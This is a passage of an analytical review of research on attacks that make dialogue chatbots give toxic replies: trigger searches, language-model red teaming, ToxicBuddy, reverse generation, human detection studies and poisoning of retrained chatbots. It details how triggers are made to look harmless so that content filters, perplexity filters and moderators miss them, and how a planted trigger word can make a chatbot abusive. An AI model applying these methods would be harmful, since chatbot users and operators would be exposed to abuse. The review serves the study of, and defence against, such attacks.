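UTSC-1 had the highest average for all three qualities. Most of its fluency ratings were moderate or good, while UAT's ratings were very poor throughout. The team shows the averages only in charts, so the gaps are hard to quantify. Workers judged about 20% of the replies toxic for each attack, so the more readable messages provoked about as much abuse as the gibberish.

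Coherence is the least informative of the three ratings. The adversary attacked once in a ten-turn conversation, and DialoGPT wrote the other turns without any trigger. If DialoGPT drifted off topic, as small chatbots tend to, the conversation would get a low coherence rating regardless of the attack.

### How far the raters agreed

To check whether the workers agreed with each other, Mehrabi and colleagues computed Fleiss's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

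$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here P_o is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same answer about an item, and P_e is the share expected if raters chose answers at random, with each answer as likely as it was overall. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

| Question | UAT | UAT-LM | UTSC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
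| Fluency | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Toxic reply | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

Mehrabi and colleagues call this reasonable agreement, which is fair. If workers had used the three grades equally often, kappas of 0.44 and 0.59 would mean that two workers gave the same grade 63% and 73% of the time, respectively. Fleiss's kappa also counts a disagreement between poor and good the same as one between poor and moderate, so it may understate their agreement.

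The kappa of 0.59 for UTSC-1's relevance is the highest in the table, which suggests that the workers took the question seriously and that the messages differed in relevance. Kappa can only be high if some items consistently get better grades than others, so workers must have agreed that some UTSC-1 messages fit the conversation and others did not. A chart average combines the two groups, so it doesn't show what share of messages fit or stood out, which would matter to attackers and operators.

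Workers agreed less about toxicity than readers may assume from the kappa of 0.53. If workers judge 20% of replies toxic, two workers would agree 68% of the time by chance alone, because both usually say no, and about 85% of the time at a kappa of 0.53. But when one worker called a reply toxic, a second would agree only about 62% of the time. Many of the successful attacks therefore probably produced borderline replies.

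### What the raters did not see

The workers rated no conversations without an attack, so the human study has no baseline like the perplexity baseline of 39. Without the same workers' fluency and relevance ratings for ordinary DialoGPT messages, the study can show that UTSC-1 is better than gibberish but not that it is as good as normal conversation. Song and colleagues included real texts for comparison in their 2020 study of triggers for film reviews, and workers called half of the fluent attacks unnatural.

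The lack of a comparison may also have made the ratings too generous. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate short stories by Reddit users and by a version of GPT-2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Workers who saw only one kind rated the two about equally. GPT-2's stories scored 3.44 for relevance to the topic, and the human stories scored between 3.46 and 3.71 on different days. When workers saw one of each side by side, GPT-2's relevance score fell to 2.70, while the human score was 3.49. The side-by-side coherence scores were 3.39 for GPT-2 and 3.83 for people. The grammar scores stayed almost identical.

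The 2022 study defined imperceptibility by fluency, relevance and coherence. Karpinska's study suggests that crowd workers judge relevance and coherence poorly when they have nothing to compare a text with. English teachers rated GPT-2's stories lower than human-written ones on both qualities, even when they read the two kinds a week apart. Fluency ratings may be more reliable, because GPT-2's grammar was good.

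In the 2022 study, Mehrabi and colleagues required Mechanical Turk workers to have "master" status, an approval rate above 85% and more than 1,000 approved tasks, and paid them $0.30 per task. Karpinska and colleagues found that the only such filter that did much to improve ratings of human stories was a requirement that workers live in an English-speaking country, which Mehrabi and colleagues do not list. Even with strict filters, about 42% of the ratings in the story study came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story and four questions. Careless reading was probably a smaller problem in the 2022 study, since its conversations were likely quicker to read and its kappas are much higher than the agreement Karpinska and colleagues measured.

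*How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), a later study of automatic toxicity tests for large language models, used a more direct comparison. Participants saw two prompts from different methods and compared how easy they were to read. The researchers also computed the prompts' perplexity, and warned that very low scores can indicate poor text too. Side-by-side comparison gives all participants the same alternative to judge against, but it still measures only fluency.

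### What the raters were not asked

The survey pointed workers to a particular message and asked them to grade it, but did not ask whether any of the messages looked like an attack, a manipulation or the work of a machine. A user or moderator reading a log without that help might miss an odd message that a rater would mark down. But a moderator looking for manipulation might suspect a message that a rater found perfectly fluent. The ratings do not measure how often either would happen.

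Asking people directly whether a machine wrote a text can also give a different result from asking them to rate its quality. In the ChatGPT study, people who had never heard of the chatbot picked out its English answers only 48% of the time. Frequent users did so 81% of the time, and 90% of the time when a human answer was next to it. The answers were probably fluent and relevant by any standard, so a text's quality does not determine whether a particular reader will recognize its source. Noticing that a machine wrote a message is also different from noticing that the message is meant to provoke abuse.

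The workers also rated the toxicity of the reply but not of the attack message. This omission matters most for UTSC-1, which sends the most toxic of its ten candidate messages, with an average Perspective score of 0.61. An insult can be grammatical, refer to what the other speaker just said and keep an argument going, so it could get top scores for fluency, relevance and coherence. Yet hostility is what a human reader is most likely to notice, and what a content filter checks for.

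Mehrabi and colleagues chose UTSC-1 for the human study because it was the strongest of their UTSC attacks. They published no human ratings or perplexity scores for UTSC-3, whose milder messages would have passed a content filter but rarely got a toxic reply.

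## 2022: models trained to write harmless-looking questions

UTSC-1's messages read fairly well, but most were hostile enough that a content filter would have stopped them. In the same year, three other teams had a language model write the whole message instead of searching for trigger words. Such a model writes readable text by default, so two of the teams could also work on making the messages less toxic. All three methods used only the chatbots' replies, so they would also work on a chatbot whose internals the attacker cannot see.

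### Asking a language model for questions

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a chatbot that DeepMind had built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before others do. In the simplest method, they asked Gopher for lists of questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million, and 3.7% drew a reply that a classifier judged offensive. They then trained Gopher further by reinforcement learning, with larger rewards for questions that drew more offensive replies. The strongest version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". A version with a larger penalty for departing from the original model wrote more varied questions and drew offensive replies 13.9% of the time. Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023),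 in *No Offense Taken*, built a similar system from smaller, publicly available models.

### ToxicBuddy

Si and colleagues started with a million posts from 4chan's Politically Incorrect board, which is known for abuse, and a million from four Reddit communities about humor, films, politics and world news. They sent each post as a single message to two chatbots, the smallest BlenderBot and a larger one trained on Twitter conversations. They scored the posts and replies with Perspective API, using the usual toxicity threshold of 0.5.

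The main measure was the non-toxic-to-toxic rate (NT2T), the share of all query-response pairs in which a non-toxic query gets a toxic response. For the 4chan posts, the rate was 5.21% with BlenderBot and 2.68% with the Twitter chatbot. For the Reddit posts, it was between 0.45% and 1.46%.

BlenderBot gave more of its toxic replies to harmless 4chan posts than to toxic ones, but only because harmless posts were more common. It gave toxic replies to about 7% of harmless posts and about 11% of toxic ones. Many of the harmless posts that drew toxic replies were questions, often about race, gender or politics. Others were generic, such as questions about what somebody meant by a remark, and scored below 0.1 for toxicity. Si and colleagues suggest that a rare word in such a question may lead the chatbot to answer almost at random.

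ToxicBuddy, their attack, learns to write more posts of this kind:

1. Keep the harmless 4chan posts that drew a toxic reply from one of the chatbots. For the Twitter chatbot, 2.68% of a million is about 27,000 posts.
2. Fine-tune the smallest GPT-2 on these posts as ordinary text, so that it learns to write similar ones.
3. Have it write 3,000 new messages.

Step 2 does not reward GPT-2 for provoking toxic replies, so the method works only if the successful posts share something GPT-2 can imitate. For the Twitter chatbot they apparently did, since the new messages had an NT2T of 23.47%, almost nine times the rate for the original posts. For BlenderBot, the same procedure lowered the rate from 5.21% to 2.70%. Si and colleagues think this chatbot may be so sensitive to wording that a small change makes an attack fail.

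They also tried two refinements on the Twitter chatbot. In one, they sorted the kept posts into 100 clusters by meaning and trained GPT-2 only on the 25 clusters with the most toxic replies, which raised the rate to 37.67%. In the other, GPT-2 had to start each message with a three-word opening common among the kept posts, which gave a rate of 32.60%. Both refinements made the messages more alike.

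### Chatbots that played no part in the training

Si and colleagues then sent the messages written for the Twitter chatbot to three other chatbots, including the medium-sized DialoGPT. For comparison, they also sent polite small talk, messages crowd workers had written to be offensive, and messages from Xu and colleagues' collection of human attacks. The last three columns give the NT2T.

| Messages | Average toxicity | BlenderBot-medium | BlenderBot-large | DialoGPT |
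|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicBuddy | 0.223 | 3.27% | 6.67% | 8.27% |
| ToxicBuddy, 25 clusters | 0.185 | 4.03% | 10.57% | 10.43% |
| ToxicBuddy, fixed openings | 0.235 | 3.97% | 9.90% | 10.70% |
| Polite small talk | about 0.11 | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.00% |
| Offensive messages | 0.671 | 0.67% | 1.00% | 0.67% |
| Human attacks | 0.423 | 2.01% | 3.50% | 1.69% |

ToxicBuddy had the highest rates on all three chatbots, although it had never exchanged messages with any of them before the test. On DialoGPT, it succeeded with 248 of 3,000 messages (8.27%), so chance can't explain its lead over the human attacks. The rates for the offensive messages are much less certain. They are all close to multiples of a third of a percent, which suggests a set of about 300 messages, so a rate of 0.67% would be only two replies.

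A safety filter from the ParlAI toolkit reduced the rates for the basic version to 0.37%, 0.80% and 2.93%. Messages that Perspective API scores as harmless can therefore still fail if the operator uses a different classifier, though Si and colleagues do not say whether the filter checked the messages, the replies or both.

### What counting only harmless messages does

NT2T does not count toxic replies to toxic messages. This makes sense if the attacker has to get past a content filter, but it puts human attackers at a disadvantage because many of their messages are openly hostile.

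The ranking changes when toxicity is averaged over the replies to every message. By this measure, human attacks did slightly better than the basic ToxicBuddy on both BlenderBots, averaging 0.152 compared with 0.142 on BlenderBot-medium and 0.206 compared with 0.180 on BlenderBot-large. ToxicBuddy with fixed openings did slightly better than the human attacks on both. The basic ToxicBuddy beat the human attacks by both measures only on DialoGPT, where it averaged 0.182 compared with 0.135.

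Perez and colleagues published enough detail to calculate both kinds of rate for the same questions. The human-written questions come from the same collection of attacks that Si and colleagues used, and one classifier judged both the questions and the replies.

| Questions | Offensive replies, all questions | Offensive replies to harmless questions, as a share of all questions | Chance that a harmless question drew an offensive reply |
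|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, no extra training | 3.7% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Gopher, milder reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 8.7% | 10.1% |
| Human attackers | 11.7% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

The text of the paper attributes the 8.7% to the strongest reinforcement-learning version, but the figures only add up for the milder one.

The human attackers were about three times as successful as Gopher without extra training when all questions were counted. The two were level when only successes from harmless questions were counted, as in NT2T. The human attackers wrote fewer harmless questions, but each of those was more likely to succeed than one of Gopher's. ToxicBuddy's lead over people is therefore partly a result of the measure, though the measure probably doesn't explain the whole lead on DialoGPT. The lead is good evidence that ToxicBuddy is better at producing messages that Perspective API passes, but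 weaker evidence that it is better at provoking chatbots.

### The rerun of UAT-LM

Si and colleagues also compared ToxicBuddy with UAT-LM, the 2022 search that favors triggers with high probability under a language model. They put the UAT-LM trigger in front of Reddit texts from the original experiment and sent each result as a single message. UAT-LM's NT2T was 0% on BlenderBot-medium and 2.00% on DialoGPT, compared with 3.27% and 8.27% for ToxicBuddy. The UAT-LM messages were also more toxic, averaging 0.303 compared with 0.223. They could not run the search on BlenderBot-large because the model was too big for their graphics processor.

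In Mehrabi and colleagues' own experiment, UAT-LM provoked a toxic reply in about 20% of conversations. Several changes could explain the drop to 2% in Si and colleagues' rerun. The original attack came on the third turn of a conversation. The rerun had no conversation and put the trigger in a message with other text, which may have weakened its effect. Mehrabi and colleagues attacked the small DialoGPT, while Si and colleagues attacked the medium one. The rerun also used beam search, which keeps several candidate replies as it generates them and returns the most probable, so it misses some abusive replies that sampling would produce.

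The measure also changed, since Mehrabi and colleagues counted toxic replies to toxic triggers. How much this matters depends on how many messages scored below 0.5 and so counted as harmless. Scores can't be negative, so if the average is 0.303, at least 39% must have scored below 0.5. If 20% of these had succeeded, as in the original experiment, the NT2T would have been at least about 8%. The change of measure alone can therefore explain the drop only if harmless messages were much less likely than toxic ones to get toxic replies.

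Si and colleagues don't report how many messages the rerun used. If there were 100, then 2.00% would be two replies, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 7%.

UTSC-3, which sends the least toxic candidate, would have been a fairer comparison for ToxicBuddy than UAT-LM. It succeeded in between one and nine of 100 conversations, a range that includes ToxicBuddy's 8.27%. Si and colleagues did not run it, so there is no direct comparison between ToxicBuddy and the 2022 attack with the most similar aim. ToxicBuddy has the practical advantage of not needing a copy of the chatbot.

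### Writing the message backward from the reply

ToxicBuddy trained GPT-2 on posts without the replies they provoked. *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation* (2022) instead trained a model to write a message that could have come before a given unsafe reply. Liu and colleagues had trained a model to do this on Twitter posts in 2019, but the newer method added controls for the toxicity and effectiveness of the messages.

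They sent 38,472 messages from Xu and colleagues' human attacks to BlenderBot, DialoGPT and a third chatbot, Plato-2, and sampled ten replies to each message from each chatbot. A message's induction rate is the share of its replies that were unsafe, meaning that either Perspective API or a classifier that also reads the message flagged them. More toxic messages generally had higher induction rates, but the subject mattered too. Insults were more toxic than threats, yet provoked fewer unsafe replies from all three chatbots.

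The team kept the 14,302 messages with an induction rate of at least 50% on every chatbot and fine-tuned DialoGPT to predict each message from a reply to it. This is the basic reverse model, and it is likely to write hostile messages because it learned from hostile ones. To steer it, the team combined its probabilities with those of two other models:

$$\tilde P(c_t\mid c_{<t},r)\;\propto\;P_\theta(c_t\mid c_{<t},r)\left(\frac{P_\theta(c_t\mid c_{<t},r)}{P_\gamma(c_t\mid c_{<t},r)}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{P_\theta(c_t\mid c_{<t},r)}{P_\varphi(c_t\mid c_{<t})}\right)^{\beta}$$

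Here *r* is the unsafe reply, *c_t* is the next token of the message and *c_{<t}* are the tokens before it. P_θ is the basic reverse model. P_γ is a reverse model trained only on messages with a toxicity score above 0.5, and P_φ is a language model that generates messages without the reply as input.

The weight α controls toxicity. If the toxic model gives a word a higher probability than the basic model does, the first fraction is below 1 and the word becomes less likely. The weight β controls effectiveness, through Bayes' rule:

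$$P(r\mid c)=\frac{P(c\mid r)\,P(r)}{P(c)}$$

The reply *r* is given, so P(r) is the same for every message. A message therefore makes the reply more probable when P(c | r) is large compared with P(c). The second fraction estimates this ratio word by word, so it favors words that fit this reply over words that could appear in any message.

### How reverse generation relates to UAT-LM

Bayes' rule also shows how this method relates to the earlier searches. With α at 0 and exact probabilities for whole messages, the logarithm of the score is, apart from a constant,

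$$\log P(c)+(1+\beta)\log P(r\mid c)$$

With β at 0, this is approximately the UAT-LM objective. The match isn't exact because the generator applies the formula one token at a time and its probabilities come from human attacks, whereas UAT-LM uses those of the chatbot under attack. With β at 2, the reply counts three times as much as the fluency of the message. A large β comes close to the plain search.

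UAT-LM and a generator can have nearly the same objective and still produce very different text. The generator has an advantage because it writes each word to follow the words before it, while UAT-LM may never reach a fluent string.

### Two weights that pull in different directions

The table below uses invented probabilities to show how the weights affect three possible next words. The last four columns give each word's rounded share of the three words' total probability after steering.

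| Next word | Basic reverse model | Toxic reverse model | Model that ignores the reply | α = 0, β = 0 | α = 2, β = 0 | α = 0, β = 2 | α = 2, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile word | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 30% | 3% | 65% | 10% |
| A word about the reply's subject | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 24% | 37% | 33% | 85% |
| A bland word | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 45% | 60% | 2% | 5% |

Raising only α makes the generator favor the bland word, while raising only β makes it favor the hostile word, because hostile words are typical of messages that precede abuse. With both weights at 2, it usually chooses the word about the reply's subject, which is fairly polite and still associated with the reply.

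The team's measurements follow the same pattern. They computed perplexity with the large version of GPT-2.

| α | β | Perplexity | Toxicity of the message | Induction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26.34 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 37.85 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 2 | 30.58 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 43.04 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

With α alone, toxicity fell by almost half and the induction rate barely changed. This is the most surprising result in the table, since both Xu and colleagues and Mehrabi and colleagues had found that politer messages work less well. With β alone, the messages became more effective and more toxic. With both, the induction rate rose from 0.63 to 0.72 and toxicity fell from 0.44 to 0.37, while perplexity rose from 26.34 to 43.04, an increase of about half a nat per token.

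That increase is small compared with the gap between UAT-LM and UTSC-1, and a perplexity filter would probably struggle to detect these messages. A content filter could still stop some of them, because many could score above 0.5 even though the average toxicity is 0.37. An attacker worried mainly about content filters would do better with α at 2 and β at 0.

### A collection that is larger but more toxic

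The team also used reverse generation to extend the 14,302 human messages to a collection of 122,692, called BAD+. In the first round, the model wrote 42,906 messages, about half of which (22,069) had an induction rate of at least 50% on all three chatbots. For subjects with few examples, such as medicine, the team added the subject's name after the reply. This raised the share of medical messages from 5% to 19%.

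The team built BAD+ without the toxicity control. Its messages are more toxic on average than the human messages, at 0.57 compared with 0.47, so the published collection is not a set of harmless-looking messages. They are also slightly more effective, with an induction rate on DialoGPT of 0.78 compared with 0.75. The team's evidence that reverse generation can produce harmless-looking messages is the trade-off table, which comes from a separate, smaller test.

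The team built BAD+ to make chatbots safer. They trained DialoGPT to answer dangerous messages by suggesting another topic, and its rate of unsafe replies on a test set fell from 47.5% to 17.4% when the training messages had high induction rates, and to 20.7% when they were less effective. The team also compared basic reverse generation with a model that writes messages without seeing a reply, similar to Perez and colleagues' approach. Of the 100 noun phrases most likely to provoke unsafe replies, 53 from reverse generation did not appear in the human messages, compared with 16 from the direct method. Reverse generation therefore seems to find more kinds of provocation that people had not tried. *Reverse Constitutional AI*, by Fang, Luo and colleagues, continues this line of research with a method that generates toxic test data without human annotators.

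DialoGPT gave unsafe replies to about three quarters of the messages in BAD+ but to only 8.27% of ToxicBuddy's. This doesn't show that reverse generation is nine times as effective, because the BAD+ team chose messages that worked on DialoGPT, allowed the messages themselves to be toxic, sampled DialoGPT's replies instead of using beam search, and counted a reply as unsafe if either of two classifiers flagged it.

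### Classifiers, annotators and suspicion

Both methods rely on classifiers, so their success rates are only as reliable as the classifiers' judgments. Three members of Si and colleagues' team labeled 950 messages and replies and compared their majority verdict with Perspective API's. They agreed with only about half of its toxic verdicts (precision 0.53), and it missed about a third of the texts they considered toxic (recall 0.64), for an F1 score of 0.58. For example, Perspective API flagged a remark that something makes a person look silly and missed a racist generalization that contained no rude words.

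The measured rate of toxic replies also depended on the classifier. On DialoGPT, a ParlAI safety classifier flagged only 3.70% of the replies to ToxicBuddy, fewer than half as many as Perspective API. The safety classifier had been the more sensitive of the two in Mehrabi and colleagues' experiment. But in Si and colleagues' check it missed even more toxic text than Perspective API, with a recall of 0.27, so its lower figure may not be more accurate.

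The reverse-generation team tested its classifiers on 100 pairs of messages and replies and reported 86% accuracy. That figure isn't directly comparable to Perspective API's F1 of 0.58 on Si and colleagues' texts, because accuracy and F1 can differ widely when toxic text is rare. Si and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other 92.9% of the time with a kappa of 0.63, which implies that they labeled about 11% of the texts toxic. Perspective API's accuracy on those texts would then have been about 90%, and a program that never called anything toxic would have scored 89%. If about half of the 100 pairs were unsafe, which is plausible for messages chosen to provoke, 86% accuracy would be a much stronger result than Perspective API's.

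Perspective API's misses also affect how harmless ToxicBuddy's messages are. Si and colleagues trained GPT-2 to imitate 4chan posts that scored below 0.5 and drew a toxic reply. Hostile posts are more likely to draw toxic replies, so those that Perspective API had missed were probably overrepresented in the training data. Three of the published example posts are questions about Jews that scored between 0.31 and 0.49, and a reader could well find them hostile.

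Neither team asked people whether the messages looked suspicious. Si and colleagues' annotators judged only toxicity, and the human labels for reverse generation served only to check the classifiers. Si and colleagues also sent each message on its own, so ToxicBuddy's messages never had to fit a conversation. One of the published messages mentions the 4chan board by name, and another is a loaded question about Americans. A moderator might notice either in an unrelated chat, but a content filter would probably let both through.

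## 2023: whether human readers notice adversarial text

None of the teams that attacked chatbots between 2018 and 2022 showed readers a mixture of attacked and ordinary conversations and asked which were which. Researchers have run such tests for attacks on text classifiers. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy ran a large one for *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), with 378 adults and more than 3,000 short English reviews. Of the 16 earlier papers they examined, 12 had ten or fewer human participants, including three that had none.

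### Nine ways of swapping words

A word-swap attack takes a review that a classifier correctly labels positive or negative and replaces words, often with near-synonyms, until the label flips. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine such attacks on classifiers trained on film and service reviews. They kept texts of up to 50 words with at most 40% of the words replaced.

They recruited 178 readers through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and 200 through Prolific, a site for paid studies. The questionnaire began by explaining that a program had altered some texts by replacing words, so the readers knew what to look for. It had three parts:

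1. Each reader saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time and in random order, and never two versions of the same text. For each, the reader chose between "Written by a human" and "Computer-altered". Readers who chose the second answer also marked the words they thought the program had changed.
2. Each reader saw four more altered texts. This time the questionnaire gave the number of altered words, and the reader marked exactly that many.
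3. The reader compared these four texts with their originals.

In the first part, readers suspected 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. Depending on the attack, the rate for altered texts ranged from 46.5% to 68.5%. Suspicion rose with the share of replaced words, and more than a quarter of the judgments were of texts in the most heavily altered group. An attacker who changed only a few words would probably arouse less suspicion than the 60.33% average suggests.

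Readers who did not know how many words had changed found 45.28% of the altered words in texts they had already called altered. Dyrmishi and colleagues summarize this as detecting almost half of the altered words, but if readers had noticed none in the other altered texts, the share across all altered texts would be about 27%.

When readers knew how many words had been replaced, they found 52.38% of them. Replaced words made up roughly a quarter of a typical text in that part of the study, so the readers did about twice as well as they would have by marking words at random.

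### What made a text look suspicious

Clarity had the strongest relationship with suspicion. Readers suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear, which is close to the 21.43% for originals. The gap would probably be larger if only very clear originals were counted, because some of the originals were unclear too.

Dyrmishi and colleagues were surprised to find that readers were more likely to see grammatical errors in texts they took for human writing. This result may come from a coding mistake. The questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors, but the analysis seems to treat "yes" as a report of errors. The attacks that produced the most errors in the first part of the questionnaire, by the paper's count, introduced the fewest in the third part, where readers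 could see the originals. The correlation between the two measures across the nine attacks is −0.91. Swapping "yes" and "no" in the first part would remove the contradiction, and readers would then have suspected 73.0% of the ungrammatical texts and 44.6% of the grammatical ones.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A suspicion rate alone does not measure how well readers detect attacks, because a reader who called every text altered would catch all of them. Psychologists therefore use two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of altered texts that readers call altered, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of originals that they call altered. The sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d prime") combines them:

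$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the center. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1.

The formula assumes that every text strikes the reader as having some degree of oddness. The oddness of original texts follows a bell curve, and the oddness of altered texts follows the same curve shifted up by d′ standard deviations. The reader says "altered" whenever the oddness exceeds a personal cutoff. A more suspicious reader has a lower cutoff, which raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but doesn't change d′. If d′ is 0, readers cannot tell the two kinds of text apart.

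For the word-swap study, z(0.6033) is 0.26 and z(0.2143) is −0.79, so d′ is 1.05. The same calculation works for the natural triggers (NUTS) that Song and colleagues attached to real texts in 2020, if calling a text "unnatural" counts as noticing the attack. The last column gives the chance that a reader with this sensitivity would pick out the attacked text when shown one attacked and one ordinary text.

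| Attacked texts | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Correct choice from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word swaps, all nine attacks | 60.33% | 21.43% | 1.05 | 77% |
| Word swaps, least conspicuous attack | 46.5% | 21.43% | 0.71 | 69% |
| Word swaps, most conspicuous attack | 68.5% | 21.43% | 1.27 | 82% |
| NUTS triggers | 50.49% | 14.40% | 1.07 | 78% |
| UAT triggers | 72.00% | 14.40% | 1.65 | 88% |

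The word swaps had a higher hit rate than the NUTS triggers, at 60% compared with 50%. But the d′ values are almost the same, because Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers also suspected a larger share of the original texts.

Neither team calculated d′, and calculating it from published percentages gives only an approximation. The percentages pool readers with different cutoffs, which tends to lower the result. Suppose two readers each have a d′ of 1. One is suspicious, with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, and the other is trusting, with rates of 50% and 16%. Their pooled rates are 67% and 33%, which give a d′ of 0.88. A typical reader's true sensitivity in either study was therefore probably somewhat higher than the table shows.

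The "not sure" answers matter less. Song and colleagues offered that option for this question, but Dyrmishi and colleagues did not. The table counts "not sure" as not noticing the attack. Leaving those answers out raises d′ to 1.13 for NUTS and 1.75 for UAT, and counting them as suspicion gives 1.10 and 1.70.

### From reviews to conversations

These results apply to chatbot triggers only by analogy. A word-swap attack has to preserve the meaning of an existing review, so it often has to use an awkward synonym, while a language model can write a chatbot trigger from scratch. But the trigger also has to fit a conversation and may be hostile, and neither was a factor in either study.

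*Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) may be a closer comparison for messages that a model writes from scratch. In it, 25 people judged whether text messages designed to trick them came from GPT-4 or a person. They recognized 52% of GPT-4's messages and wrongly attributed 48% of the human ones to it, for a d′ of about 0.1. They were judging who wrote the messages, though, not whether the messages were attacks.

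No published study appears to have asked people to detect fluent toxicity triggers in conversations with a chatbot. The closest one concerns scams aimed at people. In *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026), 100 participants read 12 conversations and decided whether each was a scam. They identified 73.5% of the scams but only 49.5% of the harmless conversations. The paper does not report how many of the remaining answers about harmless conversations were false alarms and how many were "not sure". Its totals imply a false-alarm rate between about 7% and 34%, so d′, a measure of how well participants told scams from harmless conversations, was between 1.0 and 2.1.

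Readers would probably find a fluent toxicity trigger harder to detect than a scam. A scam usually builds up over several messages and ends in a request for money or information, which gives readers more to notice than a single provocative question does. The participants were also looking for a danger to people like themselves.

Studies of other attacks on language models have tested related questions, but not how often readers mistake ordinary text for an attack. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), which manipulates the product rankings that language models produce, participants saw two attack texts and chose the one that looked more artificial or adversarial. In *The Silent Saboteur* (2025), which attacks systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, three annotators found nothing suspicious in about 90% of the successful attacks on factual questions. There were only 17 of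 these attacks, and the annotators compared them with other attacks, not with ordinary documents.

Other researchers have judged naturalness without asking people. *LinkPrompt* (2024), which presents a method for finding natural universal triggers, used ChatGPT to choose the more natural of two texts. *One Leak Away* (2025), which studies prompts that get models to break their safety rules, treats a prompt as natural if its perplexity is below 150.

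### Why an attacker might not care

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that research on text attacks has the wrong priorities. Someone posting hate speech has to get it past an automatic detector and still convey the insult. Readers may well notice that the text looks odd, but the attacker only needs them to understand it. Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the detector, preserving the meaning and saving effort above making small changes or writing fluent text.

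Chen and colleagues built an attack from simple tricks that real users employ, such as putting a space inside a swear word, changing a letter or adding harmless words at the end. On a collection of hateful tweets, it fooled the detector 72.4% of the time and needed about 19 queries per text. TextFooler, a word-swap attack that Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested, succeeded 10.4% of the time with about 78 queries. Human annotators scored the simple attack 1.98 out of 2 for preserving the meaning of toxic texts, compared with 0.87 for TextFooler. Its texts also had lower perplexity than those of the other attacks, and Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the language model was trained on a lot of informal writing. A person would notice the tampering at once, so low perplexity does not guarantee that a text looks untouched.

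Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. Dyrmishi and colleagues build on this point, arguing that malicious text is usually meant for people, so an awkward phishing email fails even if it passes the filter. The two groups disagree less than they appear to, because Dyrmishi and colleagues also write that the right criteria depend on the threat, and they make an exception for systems that involve no people.

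Both arguments assume that the attacker's text has a human audience. A toxicity trigger only has to affect the chatbot, whose reply causes the harm. In a private chat, usually only the sender reads either message, and the sender already knows about the attack. The attacker therefore has to evade filters but doesn't have to deceive a person, which makes Chen and colleagues' case even stronger for chatbots than for hate speech.

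Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) write in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* that it is unclear how messages designed to provoke toxic replies could harm ordinary users. Whether people can detect a trigger matters only if someone besides the attacker reads it or an ordinary user might send it.

### Four people who might matter

A moderator as sensitive as the readers in the word-swap study could not find attacks by browsing chat logs. If one message in 10,000 were an attack, a million messages would contain 100 attacks. The moderator would flag about 60 of them, along with some 214,000 ordinary messages, so fewer than one flagged message in 3,500 would be an attack. In practice, a moderator would more likely start from a toxic reply that a classifier had found, then read the message before it. If that message were hostile, like the ones UTSC-1 sends,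 it would expose the attacker. If it were a polite question, the moderator might blame the chatbot and leave the sender's account open. A natural-looking trigger therefore helps an attacker who wants to keep attacking, even though it does not hide the toxic reply.

When a chatbot talks in public, as Tay did on Twitter, bystanders see the exchange, and Weeks and colleagues point out that a malicious user can provoke the chatbot in front of them. Noticing the trigger would not spare bystanders the abuse, but it could change whom they blame. Many people will blame the user if an insult provokes an insult, but they will blame the chatbot and the company that runs it if a harmless question gets a racist answer. Whether people notice the trigger matters most in public conversations, especially if the attacker wants to embarrass the company.

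Mehrabi and colleagues warn that an ordinary user may send a trigger by accident. A detection test could give indirect evidence of how likely that is. If readers cannot distinguish the triggers from real users' messages, real users might plausibly write them. Users might still write triggers that readers can spot, because a message can look odd to a stranger and be normal for its sender.

Human review of training data matters if the operator retrains the chatbot on its conversations with users. Weeks and colleagues simulated this with automated malicious users that sent abusive messages to teach the chatbot to write them. When these users poisoned 10% of the conversations with their most effective method, the two retrained chatbots gave toxic replies to 3.42% and 2.66% of harmless messages. When they poisoned 30%, the rates were 21.98% and 7.60%. A reviewer who read even a small sample would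 notice abuse on that scale.

This attack differs from the 2022 ones because, in Weeks and colleagues' setup, the chatbot learns to imitate users' messages but not its own earlier replies. A polite question that provokes a toxic reply therefore gives it no abusive message to imitate. Weeks and colleagues also tested a less conspicuous version in which the malicious user sends a harmless message containing a chosen word and then an abusive one, so that the chatbot learns to turn abusive when the word appears. A reviewer could easily overlook the word, but the abusive message would be harder to miss.

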